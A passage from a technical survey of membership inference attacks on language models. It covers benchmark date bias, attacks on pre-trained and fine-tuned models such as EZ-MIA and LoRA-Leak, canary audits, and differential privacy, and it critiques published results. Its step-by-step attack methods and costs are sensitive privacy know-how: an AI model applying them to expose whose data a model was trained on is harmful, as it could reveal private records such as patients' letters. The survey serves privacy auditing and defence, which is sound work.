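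| BookMIA | books first published from 2023 onwards | 0.88 | 0.94, 0.91 |
| Project Gutenberg | old books put online after the model's release | 0.86 | 0.997 |
| arXiv, full papers | papers from just after the cutoff | 0.68 | 0.69, 0.72 |
| Temporal Wikipedia | articles from after August 2023 | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | papers from the month after the cutoff | 0.745 | 0.753 |

The Gutenberg row shows that such differences are hard to remove by hand. The dataset's creators had matched the books' publication years, but Project Gutenberg had changed the standard text at the start and end of its files. Even after Meeus and colleagues cut off the first and last tenth of every book, word counts gave an AUC of 0.89, with "mediæval" among the most predictive words.

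Shortening the time gap doesn't fully solve the problem either. In another arXiv dataset, the members were from February 2023 and the non-members from March. GPT-4 came out in March, and Das and colleagues found that papers from that month were about 25 times as likely to contain its name or a label for submissions to one conference. A blind baseline identified 2.7% of members at an FPR of 1%, compared with 2.5% for the best attack.

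The baselines show that these datasets can't distinguish an attack that detects training data from one that detects dates, so the datasets are useless for ranking attacks. But the baselines don't prove that the attacks detect only dates. Some of the margins are tiny, and the comparison isn't quite fair because the word-count classifiers learn from labelled examples that most of the attacks don't need.

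### The same attacks on matched texts

Duan and colleagues avoided the problem of dates by using the Pile's split into training and test texts. They ran five attacks on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile. No attack had an AUC above 0.6 on any type of text except GitHub code. For the largest model and a mixture of all sources, the AUC was 0.513 for raw loss, 0.521 for Min-K% and 0.558 for comparison with a reference model. They chose the reference model largely by trial and error. Most of the public models they tried worked poorly as references, and so did all of them combined.

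The exception was GitHub code, where AUCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.72, probably because the team had removed non-members that overlapped heavily with the training set. Meeus and colleagues found that word counts separate GitHub members from non-members with an AUC of 0.51 before this filtering and 0.68 after it. The stricter filter, which raised one attack's AUC on PubMed Central papers to 0.792, distorts more sources. Word counts alone reach 0.783 on papers filtered this way. Meeus and colleagues also tested five newer attacks on the lightly filtered texts, excluding GitHub, and none did significantly better than chance.

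*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the order of training to find matched texts that a model has and hasn't trained on. Pythia's developers shuffled the training data once, then published the order and many checkpoints. A checkpoint near the end of the first pass has trained on the texts before that point but not on those after it, and the shuffling makes the two groups alike. Four blind baselines had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505. Six attacks, including Min-K%, had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513 on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and none was significantly better than guessing.

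With standard errors of about 0.013, the test could easily miss a true AUC of 0.52. Wang and colleagues also did not test comparison with a reference model, the approach that did best for Duan and colleagues and in the randomised experiments. Their result is therefore strong evidence against attacks that need no reference model, but little evidence about attacks that use one.

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, report somewhat better results on newer and larger models. They tested 18 attacks on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using data from pre-training, mid-training and post-training. Their non-members come from the same sources as the training data, either held-out sets or material that AI2 left unused. They discarded any non-member if at least 20% of its 13-token sequences occurred in the training data, then picked members that matched the rest in length,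 word frequencies and, where possible, date. A classifier based on word counts did no better than chance at telling the members from the non-members, with an average AUC of 0.50.

The best attacks averaged an AUC of 0.68. One of them, Zlib, is among the oldest and simplest. It divides a text's loss by the text's size after ordinary file compression. On pre-training data alone, Zlib averaged 0.59 and Min-K% averaged 0.57. Zlib reached 0.78 on mid-training data, mostly because curated maths problems were much easier to detect than other texts. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the members and non-members, AUCs changed by up to 0.42.

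These texts are matched, not randomised, so the AUC of 0.68 may still be too high. For several sources, the members scored just above AI2's quality threshold and the non-members just below it. The overlap filter applied only to non-members, so members could share phrases with any number of other training documents, which would lower their loss. A word-count classifier trained on a few hundred texts could easily miss such differences.

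### Text-only attacks on commercial models

The repeated-sampling attack of Yi and Li, called SimMIA, needs only generated text. To test it on recent models, they made WikiMIA-25, in which the members are event pages from 2015 and 2016 and the non-members are from March to September 2025. A later attack, WPMIA, comes from *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, which also reruns SimMIA. The AUCs on three commercial models from 2025 were:

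| Model | SimMIA, original | SimMIA, rerun | WPMIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.867 | 0.605 | 0.663 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 0.741 | 0.782 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.757 | 0.833 | 0.910 |

The two figures for SimMIA on Claude Haiku 4.5 are too far apart for either to be reliable. More seriously, the member and non-member pages date from more than eight years apart, and neither paper compares its attack with a blind baseline. Word counts would probably separate these pages about as well as they separate WikiMIA's.

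WPMIA's design may even strengthen the effect of dates. It estimates a text's log-likelihood on its own, after seven known non-members, and after seven known members. The score is the difference between the last two estimates, divided by the first. On WikiMIA's shortest texts, with a Pythia model, the AUC was 0.59 with no texts in front, 0.75 with the non-members and 0.85 with both. But the known members are all old pages and the known non-members are all new ones, so an old page may be easier to predict after other old pages, whether or not the model trained on it.

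One of Yi and Li's tests fits this explanation. SimMIA's AUC on WikiMIA fell from 0.70–0.75 to about 0.5 when the non-members placed in front of each text came from the Pile's Wikipedia articles, which are years older. Yi and Li attribute the drop to a difference in subject matter, which is also possible. Running the attack on a model trained on neither group of pages would help settle the question.

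Both papers also use the Pile texts that passed the strict overlap filter. For a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, SimMIA's AUC on these texts was 0.84 for GitHub code and 0.68 for PubMed Central papers. The word-count classifier of Meeus and colleagues scored 0.86 and 0.78. SimMIA did better than word counts on maths problems (0.91 against 0.80) and Wikipedia (0.65 against 0.58), so it may detect some real membership, though a stronger blind classifier might match it there too.

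Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. With ten samples per word, WPMIA needs about 1,000 queries for a 32-word text, which cost between $0.33 and $1.11 on the three commercial models.

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pop Quiz Attack*, use multiple-choice questions instead. GPT-4 writes four questions about each text, and the attack flags the text if the target model answers at least two correctly. The average AUC was 0.873 over six models, including GPT-4o. The non-members are the half of each dataset that the team held back, so differences in date between members and non-members aren't a problem. But Chen and colleagues had fine-tuned the target models on the other half, so the result doesn't apply to pre-training data. The threshold is also lenient, because a model guessing at random among four options would get at least two answers right, and so have the text flagged, 26% of the time.

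### Why an outsider can't measure the false positive rate

Suppose a newspaper wants to convince a judge that a company trained its model on a particular article. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that a membership attack on an ordinary article can't provide convincing evidence of this, however much such attacks improve.

The newspaper has to show that its attack would rarely flag the article if the company hadn't trained on it. Zhang and colleagues suppose that the company has collected the article with the rest of its data, then flips a coin and removes the article before training if the coin lands heads. They define the false positive rate as the share of training runs without the article in which the attack would still flag it. To measure that rate, the newspaper would have to train models on the rest of the company's data, which it doesn't have and couldn't afford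 to train on.

The newspaper can measure how often the attack flags other texts on the one finished model, but the false positive rate it needs is how often the attack would flag its article across training runs that exclude the article. Suppose the attack flags texts with a low loss, and the article gets a low loss in half of those runs while every known non-member always gets a high loss. The newspaper would estimate a false positive rate of 0, but the true rate would be 50%.

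Using non-members from just after the cutoff reduces the difference in dates, but then the newspaper can only test articles from just before the cutoff. If the company last collected articles from the newspaper's website a year earlier, none of those articles would be members. Some developers also acknowledge that their training data includes material from after the official cutoff.

The argument is convincing for models with secret training data. It is weaker for open models, because Banaei and colleagues could compare OLMo models trained with and without their test documents. A judge might need the standard it sets, but the insurer could use an attack that is usually right about letters like the patient's, even if nobody could put a limit on the error rate for that one letter.

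### Canaries, watermarks and held-back texts

A publisher can avoid the problem by adding something random to a text before releasing it. For example, the newspaper could hide a random nine-digit number in the article's web page. Such a canary has a billion equally likely alternatives. If the company didn't train on the page, the model has no reason to prefer the real number. The newspaper later ranks the number's loss among those of the alternatives, or a random sample of them. For N possible numbers,

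Pr[the real number is among the k lowest losses, without training on it] ≤ k/N

because for any fixed model at most k of the N numbers can be in the lowest k, and the newspaper chose its number at random. A number in the lowest 1% therefore gives an FPR of at most 1%, and the newspaper doesn't need to know anything about the training data. Zhang and colleagues require that the canary doesn't influence other text on the web, so it should be meaningless and hard for readers to notice.

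The bound limits false accusations but doesn't ensure that the test detects real use. One exposure barely changed the loss in the randomised experiments, so a canary that occurs once could easily go undetected. The newspaper also can't add a canary to an article that the company has already collected. The clinic may be better placed if its letters carry random reference numbers that appear nowhere else.

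Watermarking spreads the random signal over the whole text. A secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the publisher's software favours green words when it writes or rewrites the text. A model that trains on enough of this text will also overuse green words. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a passage has 28 green words where about 9 would be expected, and the probability of this happening by chance is 7 × 10⁻¹⁴. They say that detection works when as little as 5% of the training text carries the watermark. Few publishers supply close to 5% of a pre-training collection, so the method seems better suited to fine-tuning data. It also changes the wording, which a clinic could hardly accept in medical letters.

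Extraction can provide evidence about whether a public text was in the training data. If a short prompt makes the model output a long and unusual passage word for word, the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, but the model may have learned the passage from a quotation on another website. A failed attempt is weak evidence that a text wasn't in the training data, because models can't reproduce most of the text they train on.

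Dataset inference tests a whole collection, which makes small differences in loss easier to detect. Maini and colleagues suggest that an author compare published work with unpublished drafts, which the developer can't have used. Zhang and colleagues object that a final version is usually more polished than a draft, so a model may assign it a lower loss without having trained on it. They also point out that publication changes what other people write. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked the name Harry Potter at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the books would still assign a lower loss to the version with Harry Potter, because it would have trained on encyclopedia articles, reviews and fan fiction that use the name.

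The first objection still applies to a clinic's letters, unless the clinic chose at random which ones to hold back. The second hardly applies, since nobody reviews such letters online.

If the available non-members don't match the members, an auditor can try to correct for the difference. In *Shift-Aware Score Transport for Privacy Auditing Without Retraining*, Yang, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) learn how an attack's score varies with content among known non-members, then use this to predict what texts like the members would score if the model hadn't trained on them. To check the prediction, they hold back the non-members that most resemble the members, predict their scores from the rest, and lower the leakage estimate according to the error. The prediction assumes that non-members with similar content get similar scores, whatever their source. The method also requires a set of known members,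 so the clinic's auditor could use it on a finished model, but an outsider guessing at membership could not.

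## Experiments on fine-tuned models

Few researchers can repeat a pre-training run, but anyone with a good GPU can fine-tune a public model, often in under an hour. Researchers who study fine-tuning therefore know which texts are members, because they choose them, usually from a single collection, and hold back other texts from it as non-members.

### Why fine-tuned text is easier to detect

In the OLMo experiment, most of the inserted documents appeared once among 50 billion tokens. A typical fine-tuning experiment makes three training passes over 10,000 texts of 128 tokens each, or about 1.3 million tokens. Each of these texts has far more influence on the final weights, and no later training dilutes it.

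Unlike an attacker looking for pre-training data, an attacker looking for fine-tuning data can often download a good reference model, the base model. Anyone who publishes a LoRA update normally names the base model, because the update is useless without it. The base model has the same design and pre-training as the target, and it was not trained on the clinic's letters unless they were on the web.

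It is still an imperfect reference, because tuning also lowers the loss on similar letters that the clinic didn't use. If the loss falls by 0.7 on average for unused letters and by 0.9 for used ones, the attacker has to detect the difference of 0.2, and can't easily estimate the average for unused letters without having some of them.

### Tokens the model still gets wrong

Most attacks average over all the tokens in a text, but EZ-MIA uses only the tokens that the fine-tuned model predicts wrongly. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026), which introduced EZ-MIA, explains this choice by the effect of a single training step. The step raises the raw score of the correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. The increase is therefore 19 times as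 large when p is 0.05 as when p is 0.95, so training has its clearest effect on tokens that the model predicts poorly. The model still gets many of these tokens wrong after training, but it gives them a higher probability than before. In later tests, LT-MIA outperformed EZ-MIA.

For each wrongly predicted token, the attacker computes the change in the correct token's log-probability from the base model to the fine-tuned one. The score is

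EZ = (sum of the increases) / (sum of the decreases, as a positive number)

Suppose the clinic's assistant gets four tokens of a letter wrong, and their log-probabilities have changed by +0.9, +0.4, +0.2 and −0.3. The score is the total increase divided by the total decrease, 1.5/0.3 = 5. For an unused letter with changes of +0.4, +0.2, −0.3 and −0.5, it is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Because the score is a ratio, a letter full of rare drug names, whose probabilities swing widely, doesn't score higher for that reason alone.

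Measurements on a GPT-2 model tuned on Wikipedia text fit the explanation. Among wrongly predicted tokens, fine-tuning moved the correct token up the model's ranking 69% of the time in members and 52% in non-members. Among correctly predicted tokens, the figures were 32% and 28%. In a smaller test on news stories, the attack had an AUC of 0.895 with the wrongly predicted tokens and 0.797 with the correctly predicted ones, so the latter also carry some signal. The exact formula matters less than the choice of tokens. Simply measuring the share of wrongly predicted tokens whose probability rose gave an AUC of 0.904.

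The table gives TPRs at an FPR of 1%. The middle column shows results for the attack by Fu and colleagues, which trains a reference model on text generated by the target.

| Target and data | Loss compared with the base model | Self-generated reference | EZ-MIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full fine-tuning, Wikipedia | 5.2% | 17.5% | 66.3% |
| GPT-2, full fine-tuning, AG News | 2.0% | 18.1% | 39.4% |
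| GPT-2, full fine-tuning, XSum news | 14.7% | 31.4% | 82.6% |
| Llama-2-7B, LoRA, Wikipedia | 2.5% | 5.4% | 9.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, LoRA, AG News | 3.8% | 15.8% | 46.7% |
| Llama-2-7B, LoRA, XSum news | 5.5% | 5.3% | 17.6% |

EZ-MIA runs each text once through the target model and once through the base model, while Fu and colleagues' attack needs about 42 runs and a training step. With a TPR of 82.6%, 45% of flagged texts would be members if only one candidate in a hundred were a member. The corresponding figure for the best reference on single OLMo documents was about 4%.

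Results on other text were much weaker. On internal emails from the energy company Enron, EZ-MIA had AUCs of 0.72 to 0.89 but caught only 1.7% to 3.4% of members at an FPR of 1%. On biomedical papers from PubMed, it caught 4.6% to 46.4%, depending on the model. The attack also tended to wrongly flag short texts. In a test with texts of varying length, the non-members it flagged averaged 94 tokens, compared with 363 for all non-members. A short letter with a few oddly predicted words could easily cause a false alarm.

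### What the base model adds

*LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) measures how much the base model improves attacks that don't normally use it. The attacker downloads a published LoRA update and its base model, so has the weights of both, but knows nothing about the tuning data. It computes a membership score under the base model and another under the fine-tuned model, then subtracts one from the other.

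They tuned three models on news stories, chatbot conversations and medical exam questions, with 8,000 to 10,000 texts per task and three passes over the data. These are the AUCs for Llama-2-7B, without and then with the base model:

| Attack | News | Conversations | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw loss | 0.648 → 0.705 | 0.530 → 0.583 | 0.600 → 0.609 |
| Neighbours | 0.613 → 0.718 | 0.500 → 0.646 | 0.551 → 0.646 |
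| Min-K% | 0.664 → 0.731 | 0.550 → 0.595 | 0.635 → 0.674 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.735 → 0.765 | 0.687 → 0.721 | 0.689 → 0.775 |

Min-K%++ is a version of Min-K% that also takes into account how probable the alternatives to each token were. Using the base model improved the neighbour attack on conversations from chance to modestly better than chance. The improvement to the raw loss attack on medical questions is too small to mean much, since each test used only 512 members and 512 non-members.

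Ran and colleagues also attacked the news model using two other reference models, a shadow model tuned on a different news collection and a model tuned on text that the target had generated. Both helped some attacks, but the base model usually helped more. Fu and colleagues, by contrast, got far better results with self-generated text. However, according to Ran and colleagues, the targets in that study had gone through their training data ten times, and many attacks do well at that point. EZ-MIA did about equally well with the base model (0.895) and the self-generated text (0.891), so the extra work of tuning a reference model did not improve its results.

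The choice of layers to tune also affects how well attacks work. A transformer's feed-forward blocks expand each token's vector and then shrink it. When Ran and colleagues applied LoRA to all the main layers of Llama-2-7B, the best attack on news had an AUC of 0.765. Tuning only the shrinking layers lowered this to 0.585 and raised the model's perplexity on new texts only from 1.098 to 1.110. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the update during training, lowered the best AUC by up to 0.154 with little loss of quality. A clinic could use either measure with almost no downside, though neither guarantees privacy.

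### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Ilić and colleagues tuned three models on the same news stories with both methods and attacked them with EZ-MIA:

| Model | TPR at 1% FPR, full fine-tuning | TPR at 1% FPR, LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% |

They conclude that the tuning method affects privacy more than the size of the model. But LoRA's advantage is probably smaller than it appears in the table. For the two larger models, they used the same learning rate with both methods, and LoRA usually needs a higher one. The LoRA models may therefore have learned less from their data, and a model that has learned less will also leak less.

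Marek and colleagues compare the methods more fairly, because they chose training settings that gave similar losses on new text. Their attacker compared the target model's loss with the base model's. On SAMSum, a set of chat dialogues with summaries, the attack's AUC was 0.94 for full fine-tuning and 0.51 for LoRA. On data resembling the pre-training corpus, the average AUCs were 0.99 and 0.94. LoRA can therefore protect some data very well, but it gave little protection when the base model had been pre-trained on similar text.

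### Four adaptation methods with differential privacy

Marek and colleagues ran these tests as part of a large benchmark of differentially private adaptation. An earlier benchmark that they cite, *PrivAuditor* (2024), covered only adaptation without DP. Their main target was Pythia 1B. Because its pre-training data is the Pile, they could choose adaptation data with a known relation to it:

- **Overlapping:** books that were in the Pile's training set.
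- **Similar:** books, GitHub code and Enron emails from the Pile's held-out set.
- **Unlike:** SAMSum, and German Wikipedia articles.

The experiments used full fine-tuning, LoRA, prefix tuning, and tuning of only the last layer, each without DP, with DP at ε = 8, and with DP at ε = 0.1. Two attackers used RMIA, each with a single reference model. One had a shadow model, tuned the same way as the target on a different part of the same collection, while the other had only the base model. The table shows AUCs averaged over the four methods, with overlapping data counted as similar.

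| Adaptation data | Privacy | With a shadow model | With only the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar or overlapping | no DP | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Similar or overlapping | ε = 8 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Similar or overlapping | ε = 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Unlike | no DP | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Unlike | ε = 8 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Unlike | ε = 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.51 |

Without DP, the base model was nearly as good a reference as the shadow model. At ε = 8, the base model was nearly useless as a reference, while an attacker with the shadow model still did well. Based on these figures, a clinic that tunes with ε = 8 is fairly safe from an insurer who has only the base model, but not from one who has obtained several thousand similar letters.

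Ran and colleagues found that the base model was a better reference than a shadow model, but Marek and colleagues found the opposite. The quality of the similar data used for the shadow models probably explains the difference. Ran and colleagues used news from another source, while Marek and colleagues used the target's own collection.

Overlap itself made no difference. At ε = 8, the shadow attacker had an average AUC of 0.76 on books from the Pile's training set and 0.77 on held-out books. Marek and colleagues conclude that privacy risk grows as the adaptation data gets closer to the pre-training data, even if none of it is the same. The results for individual methods support this only weakly:

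| Method | Weights trained | ε = 8, similar | ε = 8, unlike | ε = 0.1, similar | ε = 0.1, unlike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix tuning | 130 million | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| LoRA | 1 million | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1 billion | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Last layer only | 100 million | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

At ε = 8, most of the effect comes from prefix tuning. Without it, the average would be 0.74 for similar data and 0.76 for dissimilar data. For three smaller Pythia models, the average is 0.07 to 0.10 higher on similar data, as expected, but for GPT-Neo 1.3B it is slightly lower.

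The ranking of methods is not stable either. Marek and colleagues recommend LoRA as the best compromise between privacy and usefulness. On GitHub code, for example, LoRA and full fine-tuning reached the same perplexity at ε = 8, but the AUC was 0.60 for LoRA and 0.83 for full fine-tuning. With Pythia 1.4B, a slightly larger model, LoRA had an average AUC of 0.98 on similar data at the same ε, while prefix tuning had 0.68. A developer would therefore have to test the particular model.

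Marek and colleagues also recommend an ε below 0.1, which looks impractical given their own loss figures. Before any adaptation, Pythia 1B had a loss of 2.747 on new SAMSum texts. Full fine-tuning lowered it to 2.251 without DP and 2.457 at ε = 8, but raised it slightly, to 2.759, at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.1, all 24 combinations of method and dataset produced a model with a higher loss than the base model. Marek and colleagues chose settings to make the methods comparable, so a developer who aimed for quality might do better. With these settings, though, the clinic would get more accurate predictions from the base model.

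### AUCs above the theoretical ceiling

Differential privacy with ε = 0.1 should limit the AUC to 0.525, yet 20 of the 24 shadow-model results for Pythia 1B are higher. The highest is 0.80, for full fine-tuning on GitHub code, and one result for Pythia 1.4B reaches 0.90. An AUC of 0.80 would require an ε of at least ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Marek and colleagues don't comment on the conflict, but their description of the experiment suggests some possible causes.

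The guarantee applies to chunks of 256 tokens, so a text would have to span 14 chunks, or about 3,600 tokens, for its ε to reach 1.39. Nothing in the description suggests that the experiments included texts this long.

They also searched over the attack's settings and reported the best AUC, which inflates results only slightly. With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, for instance, chance would typically move an AUC by about 0.013, so the best of several dozen useless settings might reach 0.53. Using few models also adds some random variation, but that should lower results as often as it raises them.

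The way Marek and colleagues divided the data is a more promising explanation. The shadow model trained on another part of the same collection. They mention that the attacker knows the exact split, but don't say where the test non-members came from. Suppose these were the shadow model's training texts. Even if the target had learned nothing and had a loss of 2.0 on every text, the shadow model might have a loss of 2.0 on the members and 1.8 on the non-members. The attack would then separate the two groups perfectly, but only because it had detected the shadow model's training data. This would explain why the attacker with only the base model never exceeded 0.52 on the same targets. However, if the shadow model also trained with ε = 0.1, the two guarantees together would still limit the AUC to 0.55.

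There could also be a fault in the DP training or in the calculation of ε. One measurement made without a shadow model is also odd. Marek and colleagues placed random ten-token prefixes before 1% of the adaptation texts and compared each prefix with 256 others that the model had not trained on. Exposure is the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates divided by the true prefix's rank. It is about 8 if the true prefix always ranks first, and averages 1.44 if the model has learned nothing. With full fine-tuning on similar data, exposure averaged 1.56 at ε = 8 but 3.74 at ε = 0.1, although stronger privacy shouldn't increase it. All the prefixes in a run used the same ten tokens, so the model may have learned these tokens from many texts at once, and the guarantee for a single chunk hardly limits such learning. That still doesn't explain why exposure was lower at ε = 8.

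Running the shadow attack on the unadapted base model would help, because any AUC clearly above 0.5 would have to come from the reference model or the choice of texts. Until someone does this, the shadow-model results at ε = 0.1 are not good evidence that DP fails, or that one method protects better than another. The average of 0.78 at ε = 8 may be inflated for the same reason, but the ceiling there, 0.9997, is too high to reveal it. The base-model results don't exceed the ceiling, so they are easier to trust.

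### Pre-training data after adaptation

Adaptation might also make the model forget some of its pre-training data. Marek and colleagues took 505 passages from the Pile that a larger Pythia model is known to reproduce word for word, and counted how many Pythia 1B could complete after adaptation. The count usually stayed above 460 with most methods, but fell to about 430 with prefix tuning at ε = 0.1.

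General damage to the model is a simpler explanation for the drop in this leakage than the one Marek and colleagues suggest, which is noise from private training. An untrained prefix raises Pythia 1B's loss on held-out books from 3.01 to 3.53, and private training at ε = 0.1 lowers it only to 3.39. Even with this damage, the model reproduced about 85% of the passages.

### Canary audits

A developer can avoid doubts about members and non-members by making up the test texts, called canaries, and choosing at random which to include. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemma 3, Google's open model, tuned on 465,611 Enron emails. They created sets of 6,000 canaries, added a random half of each set to the tuning data, and scored each canary by how much more probable it was under the tuned model than under the base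 model.

The choice of canary largely determines what such an audit can find. Random strings of tokens are easy to tell apart but hard to learn with a small LoRA update, while ordinary emails are easy to learn but too predictable to stand out. Mitchell and colleagues instead used Gemma to generate emails as canaries at a high temperature, which makes unlikely words more frequent, so the text was odd but still somewhat like real emails. The best temperature depended on how much the update could store. At LoRA rank 4, canaries close to the model's normal writing were the easiest to detect. At rank 64, stranger ones worked better. With full fine-tuning and ten copies of each canary, the audit detected even random strings almost perfectly.

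They also tested very weak DP, using a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model and one copy of each canary. They measured leakage by μ, which expresses how well an attacker can separate members from non-members as the distance between two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. At μ = 1.35, which they consider worrying, an attack catches 75% of members at an FPR of 25%. They added so little noise that the formal guarantee, even under a favourable assumption, was a μ of several hundred, which is practically worthless. But when they compared models after the same number of training steps, the noise had pushed most types of canary below 1.35. It also slowed learning, so the model needed about twice as many steps to reach the same quality as without it. By then, only the high-temperature canaries were above the threshold, so an auditor who had used random strings, invented personal details or real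 emails would have passed the model.

An audit that fails to detect its canaries is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the auditor has shown that they are easy to detect in a model trained without protection. Ten copies of each canary made up 6.4% of the tuning data, and many copies of the strangest canaries made the model worse at predicting real emails. The clinic would need to use fewer canaries, which would make its audit less precise.

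Mitchell and colleagues also considered a developer who keeps the tuned model private and publishes only text it generates. They used the tuned model to generate 100,000 emails, tuned a fresh copy of the base model on them, and tested that copy for the original canaries. An attacker with only the generated emails did much worse than one with access to the tuned model, but could still identify canaries and reconstruct the endings of some. Artificial letters from the clinic's model would therefore not automatically be safe to share.

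### One letter or one patient

All these tests concern a single record, but a patient would care more about whether the clinic used any of their letters. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2024) studies this problem. Suppose an attack on one letter has an AUC of 0.55, as it does when the attacker has only the base model at ε = 8, and that the scores for used and unused letters follow normal distributions with equal variance. If the clinic used either all or none of a patient's 20 letters, and the errors are independent, averaging the scores raises the AUC to 0.71. In practice the gain would be smaller, because letters about one patient resemble each other and the attack will tend to make the same mistake on all of them.

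However, similar letters reinforce each other during training. Mitchell and colleagues repeated each canary up to 30 times, partly to measure how well a model protects a secret that several records share. Canaries were easier to detect when they were repeated more often, so an audit with one copy of each could understate the risk to a patient whose diagnosis appears in every letter.

### Passes and data size

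Researchers who run these experiments choose which texts are members, how much data to train on and how long to train. The last two choices largely determine the result. When Ilić and colleagues fully fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on 1,000 news stories, EZ-MIA identified 54% of members at an FPR of 1% after one pass and 90% after three. In Ran and colleagues' experiments, the best AUCs approached 1.0 after ten passes. By then the models had become worse at predicting new texts, so a sensible developer would have stopped earlier. Ran and colleagues therefore based their main results on three passes.

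Larger fine-tuning datasets make membership inference less effective. With LoRA on Wikipedia text, EZ-MIA's AUC fell from 0.870 with 10,000 members to 0.797 with 50,000 and 0.724 with 250,000.

Some near-perfect attacks target models that nobody would want to use. Marek and colleagues report an AUC of 1.00 for every method on GitHub code without DP, but all four adapted models had a higher loss on new code than the base model. The clinic's risk depends on how many letters it has and when it stops training. Before releasing anything, the clinic could estimate this risk by tuning a test model on a random half of its letters, with the settings it plans to use, and attacking that model.

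## Experiments on tuned prompts and in-context examples

Soft prompts and in-context examples need separate threat models, though papers on "prompting" often treat them together. A soft prompt doesn't contain its training records as text, so an outsider can only look for their influence on the model's answers. With in-context examples, an outsider may also get the model to repeat the examples themselves.

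### Four examples or hundreds of records

Wen and colleagues compared soft prompts, in-context examples and LoRA at equal usefulness. They measured how accurately a model sorted texts with a few in-context examples, then chose settings for the other two methods that gave about the same accuracy. Their attacker has probability access and uses only the raw loss. These are the results for GPT-2 XL on DBPedia:

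| Adaptation | Records | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| In-context examples | 4 | 52.0% ± 23.7 |
| Soft prompt | 800 | 1.1% ± 0.4 |
| LoRA | 300 | 1.0% ± 0.7 |

Three other tasks and two other models showed a similar pattern.

The wide spread for in-context examples could arise by chance even if all prompts leaked equally, because each prompt has only four members. The TPR for one prompt can therefore only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. If the attack had a 52% chance of identifying each example, independently of the rest, the spread would be 25 points.

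Even with a TPR of 52%, the attacker needs a short list of candidates. Out of 1,000 letters, four of which are in the prompt, the attack would correctly flag about two and wrongly flag about ten, for a precision of 17%.

Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of records, because membership is generally easier to detect in small training sets. The attack was less successful with eight examples than with four, which is consistent with this explanation. But the methods also differ in what the model's input contains. When the attacker submits the text of an in-context example, the model can copy the correct label from the prompt, whereas a tuned model's input doesn't include the labeled example.

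*On the Privacy Risk of In-context Learning* helps separate the two explanations, because some of its fine-tuned models matched the accuracy of a four-example prompt with very few records. The attacker sees the probability of the correct label. The table gives TPRs at an FPR of 1%.

| Task | Records for fine-tuning | In-context examples | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5,536 | 22.5% | 1.8% |
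| News topics | 512 | 43.3% | 1.1% |
| Types of question | 32 | 4.9% | 2.3% |
| Whether a writer accepts a claim | 16 | 38.2% | 11.1% |

In-context examples were 39 times as easy to detect as fine-tuning records on the news task, but only two to three times as easy on the tasks with 16 and 32 records. So the number of records probably explains much of the difference, although the figures are rough. The fine-tuning also changed only the model's last layer and a small classifier on top, which may have limited what the model could memorise. If a clinic fine-tunes on 16 letters, they may be no safer than they would be in a prompt.

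In the same experiments, GPT-2 XL leaked less about its prompts than the smallest GPT-2 model did at similar accuracy. *On the Privacy Risk of In-context Learning* suggests that larger models are already good at classifying new texts, so having a text in the prompt makes less difference. In the pre-training experiments, by contrast, larger models memorised more.

### The example's text or its label

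An attack that uses the probability of the correct label may detect whether the label, rather than the text, is in the prompt. Models tend to favour labels that appear in the prompt, so a new letter labelled "urgent" may score highly just because an example in the prompt has the same label.

In *Flocks of Stochastic Parrots*, Duan, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023) prompted a GPT-3 model with a single DBPedia example and compared it with 50 randomly chosen non-members. Across 100 such prompts, the attack had an average AUC of 0.84. But DBPedia has 14 classes, so only about one non-member in 14 would share the example's label. A model that always favoured this label, without recognising the text, could produce an AUC of up to 0.96. The 0.84 is therefore weak evidence that the attack can distinguish between texts with the same label.

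The 52% TPR that Wen and colleagues report is much harder to explain by labels alone. About 26% of non-members would share a label with at least one of four random DBPedia examples. If only labels mattered, these non-members would score as high as members. To keep the overall FPR at 1%, the attacker could flag only about 4% of them and would then catch only about 4% of members, so an attack that catches 52% must be detecting the texts themselves.

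### Soft prompts under stronger attacks

An attack that uses only the raw loss is weak, so its failure doesn't show that soft prompts are safe. In *Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) used LiRA with eight shadow models to attack soft prompts of 100 vectors on RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million parameters. The attack had an AUC of 0.561 on SST-2, a dataset of film reviews labelled positive or negative.

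This result is closer to Wen and colleagues' than it looks. If member and non-member scores are normally distributed with equal variance, an AUC of 0.561 corresponds to a TPR of about 1.7% at an FPR of 1%, compared with 1.1% for raw loss on DBPedia.

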